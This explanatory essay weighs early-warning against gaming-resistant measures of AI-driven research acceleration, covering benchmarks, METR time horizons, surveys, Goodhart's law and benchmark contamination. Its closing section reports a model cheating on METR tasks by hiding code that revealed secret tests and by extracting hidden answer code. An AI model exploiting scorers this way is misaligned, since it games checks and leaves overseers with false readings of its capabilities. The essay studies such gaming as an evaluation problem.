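# Early warning versus resistance to gaming in measures of AI research acceleration

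## What is measured, and why timing and gaming both matter

AI research automation is the use of AI to do part of the work of building and improving AI systems. That work includes choosing which ideas to try, writing experiment code, collecting data, monitoring training runs for faults and interpreting the results. AI companies already give a good deal of it to their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

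If AI speeds up AI research, better models should come sooner, and those models can then speed up the research again. Acceleration here means a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with a stated earlier period. Takeoff monitoring means watching for signs that AI-driven research is speeding up progress, possibly in a self-reinforcing way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on this subject, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants disagreed widely about how likely extreme acceleration is, but most accepted that it is possible. They also thought it could come as a surprise, because a company could speed up enormously in secret and show few outward effects until the resulting systems began to act in the world.

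Some companies have therefore adopted threshold policies, which call for specified safeguards or restrictions once an indicator, or a judgment based on indicators, passes a stated level. The anchor is the indicator used to decide whether the threshold has been passed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's policy. The company passes its threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's contribution, rather than growth in computing power (compute) or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

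Anyone who writes or enforces such a rule has to choose a number to watch, and a number that moves late is of limited use. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. People also have a reason to influence a number once it has consequences. The choice is hard because the numbers that move earliest are often the ones a developer can most easily influence.

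### From a capable model to faster progress

AI speeds up AI progress, if it does, through a chain of steps:

1. A model becomes able to do research tasks.
2. Research staff adopt it.
3. The researchers work faster.
4. The faster work turns up better methods for building models.
5. The next models improve faster than earlier ones did.

The models this chain produces are then used at its start, which is where the idea of a self-reinforcing process comes from. But each step can lose some of the gain. Capable models do not always make people faster. Toner and colleagues cite a 2025 trial with experienced programmers as evidence that AI tools can slow developers down. Even when people do work faster, their organisation may not. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this, as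 its staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also cautions against reading rising automation as a sign of takeoff, because more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

How much gets lost? Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by an AI safety research group, offers a rough calculation. It starts from a quantity it calls serial labor acceleration. Imagine that a company could give up its AI tools and have staff who do everything, meetings and thinking included, L times faster. The L at which the company would be indifferent is its serial labor acceleration. If C is the factor by which compute for experiments grows, then

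speed of AI research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

With C unchanged and L at 4, research goes about 2.15 times faster. On this estimate, better methods account for roughly two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, so overall progress speeds up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take an L of about 5.3. These exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those the same fourfold speed-up of staff would make overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast as before.

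Cotra does a similar calculation in reverse. For overall progress to double through better methods alone, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and she calls the result very uncertain.

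On either calculation, a large change among the staff corresponds to a modest change in the models. A 4x from a survey and a 1.75x from a trend in model performance could describe the same company in the same month, and converting one figure into the other requires modeling the steps between them.

### Where each indicator takes its reading

| Indicator | What it records | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | A model's score on a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which any developer can test and improve a model | 1 |
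| Productivity trial | Uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, under controlled conditions | 3 |
| Staff survey | What researchers report about their use of AI and what they gain from it | 2 and 3 |
| Operational records | Traces of the work itself: who or what wrote the code, how staff spend their hours, where compute goes, headcount | 2 and 3 |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the compute it takes to reach a fixed score | 4 |
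| Slope of a capabilities index | The yearly rise in a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks | 5 |

The trials, surveys and records are field measures, meaning they measure real research work or its results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these types in a longer list of proposed metrics.

Benchmarks differ in how much of a research job they cover. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. In CORE-Bench, it gets the code and data of a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models scored about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later, meaning they scored so high that the test no longer registered improvement. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic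 reports a time horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

Surveys are easy to run, but their answers depend heavily on what the question means. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that output with Claude Mythos Preview was four times what it would be without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research put serial labor acceleration at about 1.55x. These estimates may be compatible, because "uplift" has at least four meanings. It can mean that staff do everything faster, or that the company has the equivalent of several times the staff, which is worth much less. It can mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, a figure that rises when people use AI for low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped.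 It can also mean the fraction of the work that AI does.

With operational records, nobody has to estimate anything from memory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of three such records: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Exact records can still be hard to interpret. Headcount, for example, may not fall as automation advances, because human labor can become more valuable just before full automation, as Chan and colleagues point out, and companies would then keep hiring.

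### Four properties of an indicator

Lead time is the time between an indicator's signal reaching decision makers and the event it warns of. Collection, analysis and publication all shorten it. Lead time also depends on which event is meant. A survey that finds large uplift comes too late to warn of adoption, but it may come well before the models that the faster work will produce. Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to lead "because capabilities precede adoption", and information from inside companies to lag.

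Resistance to optimization is the degree to which an indicator still measures what it is meant to measure when the people measured have reason to influence it. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's more easily than it can shift a year of time records across its whole research staff. Developers may have reason to push an indicator up or down. High scores help sell a model and recruit staff, but a high reading of acceleration may alarm the public or oblige the company to adopt costly safeguards.

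Observability, meaning who can see the measurement, complicates this. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, but companies often use new models internally before release, and those may be the ones that matter. The labs hold most of the field data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts productivity metrics and logs of code changes among the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, and notes that they are proprietary. Even an invited evaluator may not be able to publish everything it learns. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

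An indicator is valid if it tracks real research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the benchmark evidence only suggestive, because benchmark tasks have clear goals and are marked quickly, while researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Poor validity is different from gaming, since an indicator can mislead even when nobody is trying to move it. For example, in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that it does not reward people for lines of code, but that the figure still almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

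### Levels and rates

Benchmarks give early warning and field measures give late warning, but only as a first approximation, because the same test results can be used to measure either a level or a rate.

A level is how well a model performs at a given date, and a rate is how quickly that level rises. A high score on research tasks is a leading indicator because it measures the first step of the chain, before most of the automation that such ability makes possible. When the slope of a capabilities index steepens, researchers have already found better methods and built models with them. The slope therefore measures the last step and lags behind the research, even though the index is calculated from benchmark scores.

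A change in growth rate also takes time to establish, because estimating it requires several models on either side of the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's estimates varied with the choice of breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth on the index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. A rule that triggers when the growth rate doubles would trigger only with the later breakpoint. Because so few models follow that breakpoint, it is sensible to wait for more, but waiting reduces the lead time.

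Faster growth in capability scores also doesn't show what caused it, because a new training method can speed up progress even when AI has done little of the research. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

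Field data can give early warning if it records ability. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' real working sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. The sample favors the models, since Anthropic picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement. Still, the test uses real research and concerns judgment that AI has not yet taken over, so it works as a leading indicator, though only Anthropic can run it.

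Even a lagging rate can be evidence about the future. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it reasoned that if AI had caused the steeper slope, an earlier model was responsible, not the one under assessment. Redwood Research thinks this gets the inference backward, because if weaker models already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce a larger one.

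## How early public benchmarks give warning

A benchmark gives early warning because it tests a skill by itself. The evaluator sets up the computer, writes clear instructions and decides what counts as success, and the model only has to succeed some of the time. For a company to use a model for the same work every day, the model must succeed reliably, cost less than the staff time it saves and handle a codebase that nobody has tidied up for it. Staff also have to learn when to rely on it. Most of a benchmark's lead time comes from the months this takes.

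Reliability is the easiest part to quantify because METR measures time horizons at both 50% success, the usual standard, and a stricter 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, and that both were doubling about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) infers from this that if models can do a task half the time now, they should manage it 80% of the time about 14 months later, after two doublings. Reaching 95% reliability would take longer, perhaps five doublings if the same curve held, though Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure success rates that high with confidence.

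The delay is a fixed number of doublings, so it lasts fewer months as progress speeds up. METR later estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that pace two doublings take about six months.

Testing and publication reduce the lead time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, because runs break and people have to check suspicious successes by hand. It also doesn't test every model. Its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, named GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time-horizon figure.

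### Benchmarks made from research work

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench are closer to AI research than the bug fixes in SWE-bench are. RE-Bench, from METR, consists of seven machine learning engineering problems that each take an expert about eight hours. METR researcher David Rein described one of them in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The model has to work out how to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the network) have been scrambled.

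OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The AI model trains a predictor, and the benchmark compares the predictor's result with the human leaderboard. In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, the model must reproduce the results of a recent machine learning paper without the original code, and a grader checks the attempt against a detailed rubric.

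In all three benchmarks, people have already decided what is worth doing. RE-Bench supplies a goal and a way to score progress toward it. Kaggle's organizers chose the question and the data. A PaperBench paper contains an idea that worked and the result a correct attempt should produce. A model could do very well on all three while people still chose which ideas to try and judged whether a small gain would persist in a much larger training run.

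Rein gave three reasons why METR's tasks lean heavily toward software. METR worries most about risks that depend on software, cybersecurity and AI research skills. Developers put much of their effort into the same areas. And a program can check the answers, which it can't do for a short story. Research judgment is also hard to check this way, because nobody can write a quick script that tells a good research direction from a bad one.

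### How METR calculates a time horizon

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to compare models that are years apart. To get a scale that runs from the simplest tasks to very hard ones, METR chose to measure tasks by how long they take humans.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and the other seven are RE-Bench problems. To time the tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time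 instead.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. Some tasks have a graded score rather than a plain pass or fail, and for these METR set the pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, the mark is the average score that people reached in about eight hours. For each model, METR fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against model release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence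 interval of 166 to 240.

A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and the model's chance of success can differ widely between two-hour tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

The hours also reflect how long a task takes someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on code changes from METR's own work, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. So a "two-hour task" on this scale might take an insider about 7 to 24 minutes.

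### The record since 2025

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and METR added the last two models over the following months.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
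| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The upward trend is hard to dispute, but individual figures depend a good deal on the tasks in the suite. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one version of GPT-4's by 57%, though the models had not changed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. It puts the doubling time at roughly five months.

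The slope is more reliable, because a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

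But even the slope depends on the tasks and the starting date. For models released since 2023, the January revision cut METR's estimate of the doubling time from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161). For models released since 2024, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. A change of tasks alone moved the estimate by about a fifth, and an analyst checking whether progress has sped up by half has to allow for that.

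### When models reach the top of the scale

METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate a model's time horizon. If a model solves nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but give no upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts this with MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. Leading models since 2024 have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so the scores have stopped rising. METR's estimates keep rising near saturation, but their intervals widen until the estimates mean little. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that its first figure for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14 and a half hours, could have been 8 or 20 hours with one task more or fewer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

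METR could address this by adding longer tasks, but it would have to time people on them. It pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one. METR had already begun to include long tasks without timing anyone on them. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, so the top of the scale is based largely on estimates.

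Anthropic ran into the same limit with its own automated tests of research ability. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had saturated most of them and that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out a dangerous level of research autonomy. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a certain point, but not how far past it the model is or whether the next model is further along.

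METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. This update on public models added tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

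The update also tested some of the judgment that RE-Bench and similar benchmarks leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tests. He was not surprised by the results and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

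These tests can show improvement because models still fail them. If METR's staff one day want to use an evaluation that a model designed, that would suggest AI is getting better at a part of research that people still do. But experts have to read and score each attempt at the evaluation-design test, so METR can't repeat it as easily as a test that a program marks. The number of attempts will probably stay small, which makes it hard to estimate a rate reliably.

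### Checking the warning against what happened

The benchmarks can be checked in retrospect against METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary, capabilities at the company improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months.

Public benchmarks had shown signs of faster progress well before October 2025. Kwa and colleagues (2025) suggested that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and they found o3 above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not by much. Both analyses came at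 least two months before the period in which METR finds the faster pace.

It's unclear whether acceleration on public benchmarks is a sign that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four public measures in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including the time horizon. The data fit best with separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times faster. This suggests the acceleration came from the new training methods of 2024 rather than from AI doing the research. The three measures also lean toward programming and mathematics, where those methods work best. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare it with.

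Forecasts of the horizon itself were fairly accurate. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model could do tasks of about five hours, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. The work week reported in November, if it means 40 hours, is at the upper end of her range.

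Forecasts of the acceleration did worse. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's range for Anthropic starts at about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's forecast, and its central estimate is far higher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), already known for expecting fast progress, called the AI-driven part of the acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All these people knew the benchmark results well, but they had no tested way to convert a time horizon into a speed of research.

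The horizon trend would not have corrected them during the year, because it showed fast growth continuing at nearly the same rate. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January implies about 37 hours a year later. That is close to the one-work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough, since METR had changed its tasks again, and the best models from all companies together need not follow Anthropic's pace. The old task suite was also becoming less precise from February 2026, a few months into the faster period.

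Public series also leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, on public models alone, one could argue that the rate was unchanged apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR's finding did not surprise Mowshowitz, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months, and he thinks the people who were surprised should have taken the companies more seriously. If he is right, the companies' statements gave better information about the size of the effect than benchmarks did.

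There is also evidence of the opposite error, that benchmarks make models look more useful than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

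Some of that gap may come from differences in who was timed. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so if OpenAI and Google time their tasks by staff who know the code, much of the gap would appear even if the models did equally well in both settings. The messiness of real work, or errors in Naam's conversion, would then have to explain the remaining factor of roughly two to eight.

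## What happens to a benchmark once developers aim at it

Scores can also become a less accurate measure of performance on real work because developers are trying to raise them. Central banks had a similar problem in the 1970s with a statistic they had begun using to guide policy. This is now known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England.

In 1970 a group at the Bank, with Goodhart as main author, reported that changes in Britain's money stock had come before changes in its total income. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a history of British monetary policy, the group took this consistent lead as a first sign that money was the cause. In March 1972 the government adopted an unpublished target of about 20% a year for the growth of M3, a broad measure of money that includes bank deposits. By December 1973, when the government effectively abandoned the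 policy, M3 had grown by 72%.

Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes how central banks in several countries each tended to target the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation.

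Britain's next attempt at control shows how people can move a number without changing much else. Under a scheme called the corset, the Bank of England penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew past a set limit. The banks moved lending to foreign branches and to markets that the money statistics didn't cover. They could do this because no clear line separates money from other assets, as Goodhart and Crockett had pointed out in *The importance of money*. When the government dropped the scheme in June 1980, the Bank expected measured money to rise by about 3% as the lending came back, but it rose by 5% in July alone.

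Still, this history is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than its fame suggests. The 1972 target failed partly because the prime minister, Edward Heath, was reluctant to raise interest rates and didn't enforce it. Record inflation did follow the surge in M3, as the theory predicted. Broadbent (2023), in *Monetary Policy*, gives a different reason for the weak relationship in the 1980s, when broad money kept growing fast while inflation fell. Banks had started to pay interest on ordinary accounts, so people wanted to hold more money in them. That could have happened without any target. The best evidence for the law is the comparison with M1, a narrower measure that the government did not target and that kept its relationship with income through the 1970s.

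When a benchmark stops predicting real work, gaming is only one possible cause, so one has to look for what actually happened.

### Four ways for a score to lose its meaning

The psychologist Donald Campbell went further than Goodhart and argued that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more others will corrupt both the number and the activity it measures. His 1976 example was school tests, which are useful indicators under ordinary teaching but lose their value and distort the teaching once scores become the goal. A developer that puts its best researchers to work on a popular coding benchmark could likewise make the score less informative and neglect abilities that no popular benchmark covers.

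Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, the simplest of which they call regressional. If a score is real ability plus random error, picking the highest score partly selects for luck, so the model at the top of a leaderboard is probably good but not quite as good as its score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this effect stays weak when the errors follow a normal distribution. When huge errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers can go with lower ability. Leaked answers could produce errors that large, since they might add fifty points to a benchmark score where luck might add one or two.

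In extremal cases, the score tracks ability over the usual range but not at the extremes. Suppose a tenth of the problems in a coding benchmark have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Between 20% and 60%, a higher score indicates greater programming skill. Above 90%, a model can raise its score only by passing the faulty tests, which programming skill won't help it do.

Causal cases arise when someone intervenes on the score, or on something that affects it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who take two tests with correlated results. If their teacher drills general exam technique, scores on both tests may rise, but a student's score on one becomes a worse guide to their score on the other. Similarly, general ability might have made models better at both fixing bugs and judging research ideas. If developers then train models heavily on bug fixes, the bug-fixing score becomes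 a worse guide to research judgment, even though the models do fix more bugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another example, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. A model trained to score well may learn to write longer answers that are no more informative.

The adversarial mechanism requires another party with its own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law under it. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. With benchmarks, the other party may be the developer or the model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left models' manipulation of their own scores out of its analysis because the models it studied weren't capable enough to do this, but by 2026 models were.

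### A model of the developer's choice

A small model shows how the incentives work. Suppose the score on a benchmark is

s = c + λg

Here c is the real capability that a developer adds, g is effort that helps only on this benchmark, and λ is the number of points that a unit of such effort buys. Customers, investors and possible recruits together put a weight w on the score. Each kind of effort gets more expensive the further the developer takes it, so the developer chooses c and g to maximize

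w·s − k_c·c²/2 − k_g·g²/2

where k_c and k_g set how fast the two costs rise. The developer stops adding capability when the next bit costs as much as it earns, which happens at c = w/k_c. For the benchmark-specific effort, the same reasoning gives g = wλ/k_g. The inflation in the score is then λg = wλ²/k_g, and it grows in proportion to w.

Now let λ = 1, k_c = 4 and k_g = 1, so real capability is four times as hard to add. With w = 1, the developer adds 0.25 of capability and 1 of benchmark-specific effort. The score rises by 1.25, and 80% of that gain is inflation.

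If w doubles, c and g both double, so inflation is still 80% of the gain. An observer could correct for this if they knew the percentage, but nobody outside the company knows it, and w changes over time. When a benchmark becomes famous, w goes up and so do the scores, which would look like faster progress in AI even though only a fifth of the increase would be real.

Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by making benchmark-specific effort less effective. Because λ enters the formula squared, halving it cuts inflation to a quarter and lowers the inflated share of the gain from 80% to 50%. Designers can also raise k_g, for example by keeping questions private.

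In practice, capability earns money even if no one looks at the benchmark. Adding a term v·c to the developer's payoff allows for this and changes the choice of capability to c = (w + v)/k_c. With v = 4 and the other numbers as before:

| Weight on the score (w) | Real capability (c) | Inflation (λg) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
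| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Inflation's share of the whole score now rises from 44% at w = 1 to 67% at w = 4. The top row is for a developer that wants a low score, for instance because a high score would bring restrictions. Compared with w = 0, this developer gives up a quarter of a unit of capability, and its score falls by five times as much.

### Leaked answers

A developer can inflate a benchmark score by accident. Many coding benchmarks take their problems from public code repositories, which also contain the fixes. Developers train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the answers before it is tested.

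OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first and became a standard part of model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI declared it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or solutions in training. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found signs of contamination in all the major frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that nearly 60% of the problems OpenAI's models failed had broken tests.

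Broken tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, but the two faults are worse in combination. If a test rejects correct answers because it requires a detail missing from the problem statement, a model is most likely to pass by remembering the original fix. Near the top of the scale, a rising score may therefore be better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The loss affected safety work as well as marketing, because OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes tracking and forecasting these abilities.

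OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. A model has to add a feature that passes new tests without breaking the existing software. OpenAI reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At least part of that rise is presumably real, since models have improved a great deal at programming. But when scores rise this fast, a benchmark can approach saturation before anyone has worked out how much of the gain reflects better programming. SWE-Bench Pro also draws on private repositories, so one could compare a model's results on public and private code. A much lower score on the private code would suggest that leaked solutions had helped.

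METR's tasks may have leaked too. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest source of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks used in METR's original time-horizon study. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carried some risk of contamination.

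This doesn't show how much any model gained. A public solution may never enter the training data, and a model may not memorize it if it does. Leaks that helped all models about equally would hardly change the doubling time. Witkin replies that the errors need not be equal, because leaks would affect some tasks much more than others. The trend would be most misleading if newer models had been trained on more of the solutions than older ones, because part of the apparent growth in ability would then come from that exposure.

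### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also inflate a score without touching the benchmark or the training data. If a company trains ten equally good versions of a model, and chance makes their scores vary normally with a standard deviation of two points, publishing only the best result raises the score by about three points on average. With fifty versions, the average gain is about four and a half points. This is the regressional mechanism again, and the company doesn't have to say anything false, because the published model did get that score.

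Testing the chosen version again on new questions corrects for this, because its luck will not carry over. For a leaderboard, it would also help if companies had to say how many versions they had tried. The gain from selection grows slowly with the number of versions, so it is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 points, but it could easily explain a narrow lead over a competitor or a small bend in a trend line drawn through only a few models.

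Evaluators also select results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR adds models to its graph mainly when it expects them to advance the frontier. That makes sense for a graph of the best models available, but it leaves out releases that might show stagnation. The post also argues that METR's method makes steady exponential growth look almost inevitable, because a model that solves one more task than its predecessor is almost certain to continue the line. This goes too far, because time horizons could have grown more slowly if models had taken longer to solve each additional task. Still, the smoothness of the line is weak evidence that the measurements are sound.

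### Exploiting the scorer

In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating, a problem that better statistics couldn't resolve. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

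| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
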